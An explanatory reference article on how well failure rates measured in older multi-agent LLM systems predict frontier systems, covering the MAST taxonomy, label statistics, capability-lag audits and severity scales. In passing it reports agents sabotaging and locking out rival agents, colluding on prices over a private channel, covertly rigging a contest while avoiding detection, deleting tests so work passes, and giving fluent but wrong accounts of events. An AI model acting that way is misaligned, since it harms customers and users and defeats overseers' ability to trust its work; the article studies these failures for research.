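# Extrapolating failure rates of smaller language models to frontier multi-agent systems

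## What is being extrapolated, and from which systems to which?

A language-model agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude) together with its instructions, the record of its conversation so far, and some means of acting, such as running code or sending email. A multi-agent system is a group of these agents that exchange messages or act in a shared environment. Developers build these systems to split up large jobs and to have one agent check another's work. Researchers have published failure rates for these systems, but most come from models that are smaller or older than the ones companies now deploy. It is unclear how well these rates predict how often newer systems fail.

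Suppose a user asks for a program that adds up travel receipts. A planner agent breaks the request into steps, a coder agent writes the program, and a reviewer agent runs it and sends back a list of faults. Real systems divide work in much the same way. In HyperAgent, a software repair system, a planner sends instructions to a navigator, an editor and an executor.

The framework is the software that gives the planner, coder and reviewer their roles, passes messages between them and decides when the run ends. The trace is the full record of one run, including messages, tool calls and their results, and any reasoning the models show. The trace may show that the coder wrote the same function twice although the first version worked. Repeating a finished step is a failure mode, a named type of fault that can occur in many runs. The per-run rate of a failure mode is the share of runs in which it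 occurs at least once. If, hypothetically, the coder repeated finished steps in 12 of 100 runs, the per-run rate would be 12 percent, even if it did so nine times in one of those runs.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a stated date, and the date matters. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in mid-November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Sol as the model for everyday work, yet Sol scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship in September, at roughly 15 percent of the cost per task.

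### The inference and its four gaps

Let r(M, F, T, J) be the per-run rate of some failure mode when agents built on model M work in framework F on task set T, and a judge J (a person or another language model) labels the traces. A study measures r(M₀, F₀, T₀, J₀). Extrapolating means using that number as an estimate of r(M₁, F₁, T₁, J₁), the rate in a frontier system, where the model, framework, tasks and judge may all differ from those in the study.

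The dataset from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of each difference. It contains 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, labelled with a taxonomy of 14 failure modes. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, ran the agents in 721 of those traces (a count made for this reference from the dataset's list of configurations). The other models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and two that anyone can download, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeLlama-7b. Changing only the model can change the number of failures, even when the two models were released less than a year apart. In MetaGPT, a framework that imitates a software company, GPT-4o produced 39 percent fewer "system design" faults, such as ignoring the task's requirements, than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on the same programming problems.

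The arrangement of agents has changed even more visibly. ChatDev, another imitation software company in the dataset, has five roles, and its agents talk in pairs. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 coordinated over 1,000 subagents for eight days to build a working operating system prototype. This is a developer's account of one demonstration and gives no failure rate, but it shows how different an arrangement can be from ChatDev's. Much smaller changes matter too. Using GPT-4o and the same benchmark for both frameworks, Cemri and colleagues found 60 to 68 percent fewer faults of design and coordination in MetaGPT than in ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many faults of checking. Because some rates fell and others rose, no single discount factor could convert one profile into the other.

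The tasks also differ, because people give stronger models harder work. ProgramDev, the original programming set in that study, consists of 30 problems such as Tic-Tac-Toe, chess and Sudoku, chosen to be fairly easy so as to isolate the dynamics of failure. Solutions to them are plentiful online. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from her employer, the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its staff. A failure rate measured on Sudoku programs may greatly overstate how often a frontier model fails at writing such programs, and greatly understate how often it fails at a week of somebody's job.

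Detection is the easiest of the four to overlook, because it changes the reported figure without changing anything the agents do. Cemri and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model label most of the traces and checked its labels against those of human experts. With worked examples in its prompt, o1 found 77 percent of the faults that the humans had marked, and 83 percent of its labels were correct. Without the examples, the two figures were 62 and 68 percent. For every 100 faults marked by humans, o1 would therefore produce about 92 labels with the examples and 91 without (calculated for this reference, treating the percentages as pooled over all failure modes). The totals are nearly the same, even though almost a third of the labels produced without examples are wrong, because misses and false alarms happened to offset each other on these traces. There is little reason to expect the same balance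 on traces many times as long, or with a model whose errors are harder to spot.

This labelling is not possible for some systems. The same team found that Manus, a commercial agent platform, solved 60 percent of the ProgramDev problems, but they could not determine what went wrong in the rest because the platform did not provide full traces.

### Three things called failure

Cemri and colleagues define a failure as a case in which the system "does not achieve its intended task objectives". In the receipts example, the system fails if its program gives the wrong total. By this definition, the open-source systems they examined failed between 41 and 86.7 percent of the time, but the benchmarks were too different to compare the systems with each other. People also use "failure" to mean that the agents coordinate badly, for example when the coder and reviewer keep overwriting each other's edits,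 whether or not the final program is correct. They also use it when an agent does something harmful, for example when the coder deletes the reviewer's tests so that its own work will pass.

Good coordination does not always produce good outcomes. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. In the runs with 80 agents, the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposals to merge a piece of code into the shared version) and completed few of them. Newer models coordinated much better in this respect and merged most of theirs, but the games were bad in every case. Another experiment in the paper put three to eight agents into a pricing game as competing sellers. When the agents had a private channel, they had agreed on minimum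 prices by the third round. Their coordination was almost faultless, and it harmed customers because it succeeded.

Better models may not reduce every kind of failure equally. Completing a task depends heavily on skill, which is what developers mostly measure and improve, so failures to complete a fixed task should fall most reliably, though they may not fall at all on the tasks people actually delegate. Coordination depends on skill too, but also on what each agent knows about the others and on the rules the framework imposes. Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better base models will not be enough to remove the faults in their taxonomy, because organisations of very able people also fail when they are badly structured. The analogy is reasonable, but their traces come from models no newer than early 2025. A falling failure rate can also mislead, because agents can avoid conflicts without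 cooperating much. In the game experiment, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did this largely by staying out of each other's files.

Harmful behaviour is the hardest to predict, because it depends on how far an agent will go to finish its task. A more capable model is better able to sabotage other agents, but it also has better judgement, which might stop it from doing so. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model conflicting instructions to rewrite one program on a shared machine, each in a different language. Every model tested began to sabotage its rivals, for instance with scripts that found and killed their processes. The most capable models often reached a peaceful settlement, but in many cases only after locking the other agents out.

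### How much is being claimed

Claims about frontier systems also differ in strength, and evidence that supports a weak claim may give no support to a strong one. Let p be the per-run rate of a failure mode in the tested system, q its rate in the frontier system, and k = q/p the factor by which the rate changes.

The weakest claim is that the failure can occur in the frontier system (q > 0), which doesn't require a precise value of k. One clear trace of the failure proves this for the system that produced it. Extending the claim to another system requires a reason to think the cause is still present. Sometimes there is a good reason. For example, two agents with incompatible orders and full control of the same machine are in conflict whichever models run them.

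A stronger claim is that failure A will occur more often than failure B. This holds if k_A × p_A is greater than k_B × p_B. Suppose, for illustration, that the published rates are 30 percent for A and 10 percent for B. A will still be more common in a frontier system as long as its rate shrinks by less than three times the factor by which B's does. The order could therefore be correct even if both published rates are far from the frontier system's. A ranking is more likely to hold if better models change the rates of its failures by similar factors, but the differences between failed tasks, bad coordination and harm give some reason to doubt that they do.

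The claim that the failure will occur at rate x is stronger still. It requires knowing k with a small enough error to be useful. If k is known only to lie between 0.1 and 1.5 (again, invented numbers), a measured rate of 30 percent becomes a prediction of anywhere from 3 to 45 percent, which is too wide a range for most decisions.

The factor k also can only rescale failures that have already been observed. In several of the Anthropic runs with Mythos 5, the agents settled their conflict by holding a performance contest between the three languages. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust, and in its reasoning it warned itself not to get caught doing so. A weaker model might never propose the contest. If p is zero for a given failure, no value of k will yield a nonzero frontier rate, so a list of small models' failures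 is an incomplete list of large models' failures.

### Why the tested models lag, and by how much

The first reason researchers work with smaller or older models is cost. The Decoder reports that one full run of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of exam questions given to a single model, costs about $2,174 with Claude Fable 5. Groups of agents use far more text. Anthropic had 45 agents work together to search for software vulnerabilities, and the run with Mythos Preview came to 27 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At the $40 per million output tokens that Artificial Analysis lists for GPT-6.2 Astra, a run of that length would cost $1,080 before any charge for input, and a hundred runs would cost $108,000. With GPT-6.2 Sol, at $10 per million, a hundred runs would cost $27,000. (These costs were calculated for this reference.) Even a hundred independent runs would miss a failure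 with a true rate of 2 percent about 13 percent of the time.

Models with open weights, whose parameters anyone can download, also make tests easier to repeat. A research team can run them on its own machines, and the next team can test exactly the same model, whereas a company may change or withdraw a model that it offers only through its own service. Access to full traces is another reason to use open models, as the case of Manus shows.

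Reading traces carefully also takes time, and newer frontier models are released in the meantime. The taxonomy of Cemri and colleagues is based on about 150 traces that averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and each of the six experts spent over 20 hours on them. The developers of frontier models can work faster because they already have the newest models and the traces. This makes Anthropic's experiments valuable, though they cover only Anthropic's own models, mostly in groups of identical copies, in situations the company devised.

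Measuring how far a tested model lags behind the frontier requires a common scale. A single benchmark works poorly over long periods because strong models score near 100 percent on old benchmarks and weak models score near zero on new ones. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses a statistical fit to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together, which is possible because different models have taken some of the same benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

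On this scale, Epoch AI scored GPT-4o at 128.8 and, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra at 167. Lee reports 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, a normal difference because Epoch refits the whole index as new results come in. The gap between the two models is about 38 points, nearly twice the distance between the two models that fix the scale. Hong notes that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top places by November, so the gap between GPT-4o and the current frontier is even wider. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a study that tests the best model available and takes a year to appear will describe a model 14 points behind the frontier.

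The 38 points can be converted only roughly into task length. When Epoch launched the index, about five points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If the five-point relation held across all 38 points, they would represent between seven and eight doublings, or tasks about 200 times as long (a calculation made for this report). It may well not hold that far, so the figure gives only a sense of scale.

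The index has limits that matter for extrapolating failure rates. Scores near the top are uncertain, with Epoch's interval for GPT-5.5 Pro running from 158.4 to 170.3, a range equal to most of a year's progress. A single score also obscures differences between skills. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead with 167. For a team of coding agents, the software score is surely more relevant. Developers can also inflate scores by tuning models to particular benchmarks. The index rates models one at a time on tests of ability, so how an agent treats other agents barely affects its score. Epoch warns that other quantities need not change linearly with the ECI. For example, ten more points might halve the rate at which agents repeat finished steps without changing how often they sabotage each other.

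## What can a failure taxonomy say about relative risk?

A failure taxonomy is a list of defined failure modes, grouped into categories, that people or language models use to label traces. Cemri and colleagues named theirs MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy) and published a percentage for each of its 14 modes. The percentages measure only how often each mode was labeled. The risk from a failure also depends on how often deployed systems meet the conditions for it and how much damage it does, so the most frequently labeled modes may not be the riskiest.

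### How MAST came about

The first 150 traces came from five frameworks doing programming and mathematics. Six experts read them and noted whatever went wrong, without starting from a list of expected faults. They grouped similar observations and kept reading until new traces showed no new kinds of fault. This approach, which social scientists call grounded theory, works better for discovering failure modes than for measuring how common they are, because the team chose frameworks and tasks for variety rather than sampling them at random from real use.

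Three annotators then tested whether they could apply the definitions consistently. In each of three rounds they labelled the same five traces separately, argued over the differences and revised the list. By the final rounds their agreement averaged 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for the agreement two people would reach by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of labels on which the two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Correcting for chance matters because most modes are absent from most traces, so two annotators who nearly always tick "absent" will agree most of the time even if they read carelessly.

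The o1 model, which served as the judge, matched the human labels 94 percent of the time, and its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced a match about 74 percent of the time (calculated for this reference). On two frameworks that were not used to build MAST, kappa was 0.79. These are good scores, and they justified using o1 to label the full set of 1,642 traces, but they measure only consistency. Annotators can agree perfectly that an agent repeated a step without knowing whether the repetition mattered.

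### What the percentages count

| Category | Failure modes, with the published percentages | Total |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating a finished step 15.7; not recognising when to stop 12.4; disobeying the task specification 11.8; losing conversation history 2.8; disobeying the assigned role 1.5 | 44.2 |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Acting against one's own reasoning 13.2; drifting off the task 7.4; assuming instead of asking 6.8; restarting the conversation 2.2; ignoring another agent's input 1.9; withholding information 0.85 | 32.35 |
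| Task verification | Checking wrongly 9.1; checking incompletely or not at all 8.2; stopping too early 6.2 | 23.5 |

These 14 figures are shares of all the labels in the dataset, so 15.7 percent of the labels were for repeating a finished step. Cemri and colleagues describe the figures as the prevalence of each mode in the 1,642 traces, which sounds like a per-run rate. But the figures add up to 100 (100.05, because of rounding), which per-run rates would do only by coincidence, since one run can contain several failures.

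The judge marks each of the 14 modes as present or absent in a run's trace. If r_i is the per-run rate of mode i, the average run has L = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_14 labels, and the label share of mode i is r_i / L. A label share of 15.7 percent would mean a per-run rate of about 16 percent if the average run had one label, and about 47 percent if it had three.

A failure's share of all failure labels can change a lot even when its rate barely changes. For two open-weight models, the paper also gives the number of runs out of 100 that contained each failure. In ChatDev, agents built on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B repeated finished steps in 96 runs, and agents built on the weaker CodeLlama-7b did so in 97. The Qwen runs received 293 failure labels and the CodeLlama runs 801, so step repetition made up 33 percent of the labels for Qwen and 12 percent for CodeLlama (calculated for this reference). Someone who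 saw only the shares would conclude that the weaker model repeats steps far less often.

Label shares do preserve the relative frequency of two failure modes, because L is the same for every mode within a single set of traces and cancels when one share is divided by another. Step repetition has a share of 15.7 percent and information withholding 0.85 percent, so the judge found step repetition in about 18 times as many runs. That ratio is specific to this mixture of frameworks, models and tasks. An earlier version of the dataset had a different mixture, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes its category shares as 41.77, 36.94 and 21.30 percent, from just over 200 traces. The share of inter-agent misalignment fell from about 37 to 32 percent as the dataset grew, though the order of the three categories stayed the same. The team also renamed the first category from "specification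 issues" to "system design issues", so some of the change in shares may come from changed definitions.

Category names can also be misleading. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) attributes 44.2 percent of failures in multi-agent planning to specification errors, misread tasks and bad decomposition. That figure is the total for MAST's system design category, and most of the failures in that category are of other kinds. Agents repeating steps or not knowing when to stop account for 28.1 of the 44.2 points, and agents disobeying the task or the role account for 13.3.

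The task failure rates of 41 to 86.7 percent are a different measure, in which each run counts once, as a success or a failure. They cannot be used to rank the systems because each was tested on different tasks: AG2 on school mathematics problems, HyperAgent on repairing bugs from real software projects, and Magentic-One on questions that require searching the web and reading files. Rasheed and colleagues report the same range for agents "without persistent memory", but the experiments behind it never compared agents with and without such memory.

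### Comparisons within one system

MAST can help developers even without data on how often failures occur. A single trace can show how a failure happens. In one published example, an agent in charge of a phone app had the required username format but did not pass it to the supervising agent. The supervising agent kept trying to log in, and the task failed. Shared definitions also help developers distinguish faults that look alike. An agent may lack a fact because another agent withheld it, because the first agent ignored the message, or because the framework cut off the conversation history, and each cause needs a different fix.

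The labels are most informative when a developer changes one thing and runs the same system again. In traces from ChatDev, the agent playing chief product officer had ended discussions before the chief executive agent agreed. The team rewrote the role instructions so that only the superior agent could close a discussion, and told the checking agents to look for edge cases. Success on 32 small programming tasks rose from 25.0 to 34.4 percent. It reached 40.6 percent in another version, where the team turned ChatDev's one-way sequence of phases into a loop that ran until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the program satisfied every review, or until it reached a maximum number of rounds. Both changes also reduced the number of failure labels. Because the tasks and the judge stayed the same, this reduction is much better evidence of improvement than a difference between two published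 datasets would be.

### Would better models be enough?

These experiments are the main support for what Cemri and colleagues call their "conjecture" that better base models will not be enough to remove all the failures in MAST. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) quote the sentence in *The Six Sigma Agent* without the word "conjecture" and introduce it with "the study finds that". They work for the company Lyzr and propose having several agents carry out every step and vote on the result, so a finding that models alone cannot solve the problem would help their argument.

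Changing ChatDev's design while keeping the same model produced a gain of up to 15.6 percentage points, which shows that design can matter. The result doesn't show how much a better model would have helped with the same design, and both effects could be large. Even after the better of the two changes, ChatDev failed on 19 of the 32 tasks, and the experiment can't establish whether those needed more redesign or a more capable model.

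The size of the gain is also uncertain. The percentages correspond to 8 successes at the start and 13 at the end. Treating the two sets of runs as independent samples gives a 95 percent interval for the improvement of about −7 to +38 percentage points (calculated for this reference). On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming exercises, the same redesign raised success only from 89.6 to 91.5 percent, though there was little room left to improve.

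A parallel experiment with AG2 suggests that the benefit of a design depends on the model. The researchers replaced a pair of agents with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and tested them on 200 mathematics problems with six repetitions. Accuracy rose from 84.75 to 85.50 percent with GPT-4, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.4), and from 84.25 to 88.83 percent with GPT-4o (p = 0.03). A redesign that helps GPT-4o might therefore help a frontier model more, or might not help it at all.

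The conjecture is almost certainly true if it means only that better models will still show at least one of the 14 failure modes, but then it is of little use for estimating risk. It could also mean that many of the modes will remain common, which is a substantial prediction that these experiments don't test. That prediction seems more plausible for some modes than for others. A framework that cuts off the conversation history will do so whichever model it runs, but better models may disobey the task specification less often, because the team lists the limits of the underlying model among the causes. The direct test is to run increasingly capable models with the same framework, tasks and judge.

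### Failures of communication

The experts who built MAST mostly read traces of agents working together on a task. Other multi-agent systems hold debates, in which each agent answers the same question, reads the others' answers and may revise its own. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) draws on 7,300 debate runs on questions about finance, medicine, ethics, general knowledge and programming. The agents used open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. Of the runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the taxonomy is based on the 3,211 of those that lasted more than one round.

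Language models did much of the work that experts had done for MAST. GPT-5.4-nano summarised each failed debate and proposed short tags for what had gone wrong, and software then grouped the tags. The resulting taxonomy has six main categories: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. To check the taxonomy, people who had not yet seen it described the errors in 200 failed debates. The researchers could match 93.4 percent of those errors to one of the taxonomy's detailed labels and 98.1 percent to a main category.

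Failures of recovery, in which the group does not correct an earlier mistake, occurred in 94.9 percent of the failed debates. Failures of consensus, such as agreeing too early, occurred in 83.4 percent. These percentages add up to more than 100, so they cannot be shares of all labels, and they leave out successful debates, so they are not per-run rates. Pitre and colleagues also had a model that was not shown the outcome label 500 successful debates. It found at least one error in 91.2 percent of them and recovery failures in 37 percent. If recovery failures occurred in 37 percent of successful debates and 94 percent of failed ones across all 7,300 runs, the per-run rate would be about 65 percent (calculated for this reference).

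Comparing failed debates with successful ones reveals more about the consequences of each type of error than the raw counts do. Reasoning errors appeared in 35 percent of both successes and failures. Persistent wrong framing, where the group goes on misunderstanding the question, appeared in 8 percent of successes and 60 percent of failures. Some of this difference is built into the definitions, since a group that never abandons a wrong interpretation will usually give a wrong answer. Still, a ranking by frequency alone would not have shown that reasoning errors are almost no help in predicting whether a debate will fail.

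In the same study, letting the agents retrieve documents reduced the overall failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6 to 36.4 percent. Retrieval also made consensus errors less common overall, even though their share of the errors in failed debates rose.

Pitre and colleagues say that their corpus leaves out software development teams, tasks that depend heavily on tools, and long projects in which agents interact mainly through files and memory. Much of what frontier multi-agent systems now do falls into these categories. They also acknowledge that the models used to build the taxonomy may have introduced their own biases, and that new domains may bring new kinds of failure.

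### What the lists leave out

The experts who built MAST stopped when further traces revealed no new kinds of failure, but that shows only that they had covered the kinds of trace they were reading. They do not claim that the list is complete. The list has no failure mode for sabotage or secret price agreements, both of which appeared in Anthropic's experiments with newer models. A labeller could file sabotage under disobeying the task specification, but the same mode would cover a program that uses the wrong colour.

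A study that ends each trace when the program is finished would miss failures that do not show up within a single run. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) draws its taxonomy from 22 incidents over eight weeks in a continuously operating agent system. It concentrates on silent failures, in which the tests pass and the agent gives a fluent but wrong account of events. Some of these failures went unnoticed for weeks.

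Researchers also leave out different things on purpose. *Aegis* (2025) records only the first unsuccessful subtask in each failed trace and ignores errors that the agent corrects without affecting the outcome. If an agent fixes a typing error, then retrieves the wrong file and makes four more mistakes as a result, *Aegis* counts one failure, while an annotator using MAST could apply several labels. Using a broader range of sources does not remove this problem. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) combines 397 failure records from the research literature with 1,196 episodes from GitHub, and classifies them by responsible source, type, workflow stage and agent capability, none of which measures harm.

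### From counts to expected harm

For one failure mode over a fixed period, expected harm can be written as:

expected harm = rate × exposure × severity

Exposure is the number of runs in which the failure could occur. The rate is the share of those runs in which it does occur, and severity is the average harm each time. This table uses invented numbers for a hypothetical company whose agents complete 100,000 runs a month.

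| Failure mode | Exposed runs | Rate | Occurrences | Harm each time | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a finished step | 100,000 | 30% | 30,000 | $0.10 | $3,000 |
| Skips part of a check that no human repeats | 40,000 | 8% | 3,200 | $20 | $64,000 |
| Deletes live customer data | 2,000 | 0.5% | 10 | $50,000 | $500,000 |

Repeating a step makes up 90 percent of the occurrences but causes about half a percent of the harm. Deleting data causes 88 percent of the harm, but a researcher who read 150 randomly chosen traces would probably not see it.

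The example also shows why a correct projection of the failure rate may not be enough to predict the number of deletions. Suppose a better model halves the rate, and the company trusts it enough to give five times as many runs access to live data. Deletions would then rise from 10 a month to 25. A study of traces could have predicted the halving but not the company's decision about access.

The formula treats failure modes as separate, but they often are not. A skipped check does harm only by letting another fault through, so counting the full damage under both would count it twice. In the debates, agents ignored a tool's result 2.79 times as often after agreeing too early as at the same stage of debates without early agreement. Pitre and colleagues note that this does not prove causation, but the link makes the harm hard to assign to one label. An average severity can also be badly wrong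 when the worst outcomes are rare and no one has yet recorded one.

### How researchers rate severity

MAST has no severity scale. The closest thing is a comparison of successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT, from which Cemri and colleagues conclude that some failure modes are more "fatal" than others. For example, not recognising when to stop appeared only in failed runs. The published percentages imply that it appeared in 4 of 38 failed runs and none of 22 successful ones. If it had occurred in four of the 60 runs at random, all four would have been failed runs about 15 percent of the time (calculated for this reference). "Fatal" also means only that the program did not work, which does little harm when the program is an exercise.

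Annotators can instead rate each error as they find it. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four annotators labelled 841 errors in 148 traces from single-agent and multi-agent systems and rated the impact of each as low, medium or high. They rated an error low when an agent printed a file list in the wrong format, and high when an agent said it would call a search agent but only printed the request. These ratings capture differences that a count misses, but they measure an error's effect on the run, not on anyone outside it. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) reports that some of TRAIL's written justifications contradict the text that the annotators marked, and that the marked passage is not always where the error began.

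Incident reports come closer to real harm. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) confirmed 547 safety failures among 16,586 GitHub issues about coding tools. They rated each failure from 1 to 5 on a scale modelled on the one security engineers use for software vulnerabilities, which combines the damage with the effort needed to repair it. A 5 is immediate and irreversible, such as deleting 3,000 lines of working code or running up a $2,400 cloud bill. A 4 is severe but recoverable, a 3 is silent degradation, a 2 makes the code harder to maintain, and a 1 is a matter of style. They rated 326 of the incidents, or 60 percent, as 4 or 5. This share probably overstates the severity of failures in general, because people seldom report trivial faults. Researchers could apply the same scale to traces from multi-agent systems and calculate severe failures as a share of all runs.

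Severity ratings can also rest on judgement alone. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) considers how far the harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it, how independently the agent was acting and whether someone could notice in time. These criteria are sensible and would apply to a group of agents as well as to one. But the authors assigned the ratings themselves, assuming a typical high-stakes setting for each example, and call them illustrative. They rated all 12 examples high or critical, so the ratings barely distinguish one failure from another.

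*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest scheme. It defines risk as severity times probability times exposure. Exposure here means how widely a failure spreads and how long it lasts, which is slightly different from the number of runs at risk. The paper takes its four severity levels from a United States military safety standard: catastrophic, critical, marginal and negligible. In 220 runs of a system for auditing documents, the monitors produced 10,453 findings, of which 10,210 were marginal and 243 critical. Almost all the marginal findings came from one defect, a component that treated every document as an invoice. Of the critical findings, 220 came from hidden files that the test simulator had created by accident, and the other 23 concerned the system itself.

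A ranking by count would have put those 23 findings at the bottom. The team could separate them only because it had given each monitor a severity level in advance, so the result depends on those judgements. The team also ranked by severity alone. Boston and colleagues explain that estimating probability requires seeing which failures recur across versions of a system, and estimating exposure requires knowing which parts of a deployment each failure can reach. Their test could not show either because it used one system with synthetic documents.

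## How does the choice of models bias a ranking of failures?

A ranking of failures depends partly on which models produced the traces. If most of the runs in a study come from weak models, the faults typical of weak models will rank highest, and a developer who applies the ranking to a stronger model may guard against the wrong ones. The size of this bias depends on whether better models reduce all failures by a similar factor, and on how far the tested models are from the ones in use. Researchers have measured this gap for studies of language models in general. MAST runs in which only the model changed show that failures can shrink very unevenly.

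### Which models do researchers test?

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) is the largest audit. Its search of OpenAlex, an open index of research papers, for work on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026 returned 112,303 records. The audit kept the 18,574 papers that tested a named model on an applied task, such as diagnosing patients or writing code, and reported a numerical result. A language model extracted the details from titles and abstracts, and from the full text of the 4,766 papers where software could retrieve it. The two authors checked its answers against their own coding of a sample.

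Each paper's gap is the ECI score of the best model available on the test date minus that of the highest-scoring model the paper tested. The median gap across 12,668 papers was 10.45 points, about half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The middle half of the papers had gaps between 1.12 and 16.72 points, and about 17 percent had no gap because they tested the best available model. The gap grew by about 4 points a year while the frontier rose by about 12.5, so researchers were moving to newer models, but more slowly than the frontier was advancing.

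The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. Only 18.4 percent of the full texts give a test date. For most other papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the tests took place 180 days before publication. The median would have been 14.84 points if they had assumed no delay and 3.83 if they had assumed a year. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median was 3.52. These papers are not a random sample, since 28 percent of medical papers give a date but only 5 percent of coding papers do. The paper's abstract gives a median of 10.85 instead of 10.45, but that difference is trivial compared with this uncertainty.

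The method also makes a study that tests several models look more up to date, because it counts only the highest-scoring one. MAST, for example, would count as a study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has 142.0 points in the version of the index used for the audit. GPT-4o, which has 128.8 points, produced more than twice as many of the traces.

MAST's heavy use of GPT-4o is common. GPT-4o was the model most often tested in papers from 2025 and early 2026, as GPT-4 was in papers from 2024 and GPT-3.5 Turbo in papers from 2023. Readers can easily miss which models a paper tested, because an estimated 52.5 percent of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about those models. Papers also omit settings that can change a model's behaviour. Among papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, 2.2 percent of abstracts and 21.2 percent of full texts disclosed whether it was on. Few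 papers reported whether they used several agents.

Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, measured the lag in days instead of capability. He examined 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. In the median study, the newest model tested was 281 days old when the study appeared. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints. In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one of the tested model families already had a successor. Because Iacono chose the studies to cover a wide range of tasks and coded them alone, these figures don't show how common the problem is across the field.

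He also argues against discarding older work. A result remains evidence about the system that produced it, and some conclusions also hold for later systems. The next release may overturn a score or a claim that AI cannot do something, but an error pattern may persist even when the score changes. He advises rerunning a few representative failures on a newer model and stating which mechanism should carry over.

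The MAST trace in which a phone agent did not share the username format still shows how one agent can block another by not passing on information, however old the model is. A ranking of failures is more fragile because it depends on the rates of all of them, so a new model can change the order even if every mechanism on the list still occurs.

In medicine, the most careful studies mostly do not test the oldest models, even though such studies take the longest. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, analysed 11,628 records from PubMed, an index of medical research. On average, the newest model named in a study was about four months old at publication in early 2023 and eighteen months old in mid-2026. Some of this increase was inevitable, because a model family with no new releases gets three months older every quarter.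 The move to newer models offset about 56 percent of the ageing that would have occurred if researchers had kept using the same mix of families.

Randomised trials tested models more than a year older than those in other empirical studies, even after adjusting for publication date. But the difference disappeared among studies that named a model family still under development. The models in the trials were older mainly because 62 percent of trials tested a discontinued family, compared with 16 percent of preprints. Only 22 trials named a family still under development, so slow research could still have a small effect. Even so, most of the lag seems to come from the choice of model, which researchers can change without giving up rigour.

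None of these audits samples multi-agent research specifically. Bin Tareaf and colleagues group 678 records on agentic and multi-agent clinical systems but don't report a separate lag for them. The lag in multi-agent research could be longer than average because groups of agents are expensive to run and their traces take a long time to read, or shorter because many of these studies appear first as preprints. The audits make it likely that a published failure rate comes from an outdated model, but they can't show how outdated the models in a typical multi-agent study are.

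### The models behind MAST

Of MAST's 1,642 traces, GPT-4o produced 721, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 323, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B 200, CodeLlama-7b 200, GPT-4o-mini 168 and GPT-4 30 (summed for this reference from the list of configurations). The models did different work, so dividing the dataset by model would not compare them fairly. All the GPT-4o-mini traces come from AG2 answering exam questions, and all the HyperAgent traces come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet repairing software. Cemri and colleagues note that HyperAgent was especially prone to repeating steps and checking its work incorrectly. The cause could be HyperAgent, Claude or the repair task, and the dataset has no other HyperAgent runs that would help identify which.

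A fairer comparison is possible for 700 of the traces. The team gave the same 100 programming problems to ChatDev with GPT-4o, Qwen and CodeLlama, and to MetaGPT with those three models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For Qwen and CodeLlama, the team also published how many runs had each failure.

This version of CodeLlama has 7 billion parameters and dates from 2023, while Qwen2.5-Coder has 32 billion and dates from 2024. They therefore differ in both age and size, as many tested models do from frontier models. Cemri and colleagues found Qwen substantially more robust on these tasks, but report that both models failed more often than GPT-4o and Claude. So the comparison can show whether a ranking stays the same when the model improves greatly, but not what frontier agents do.

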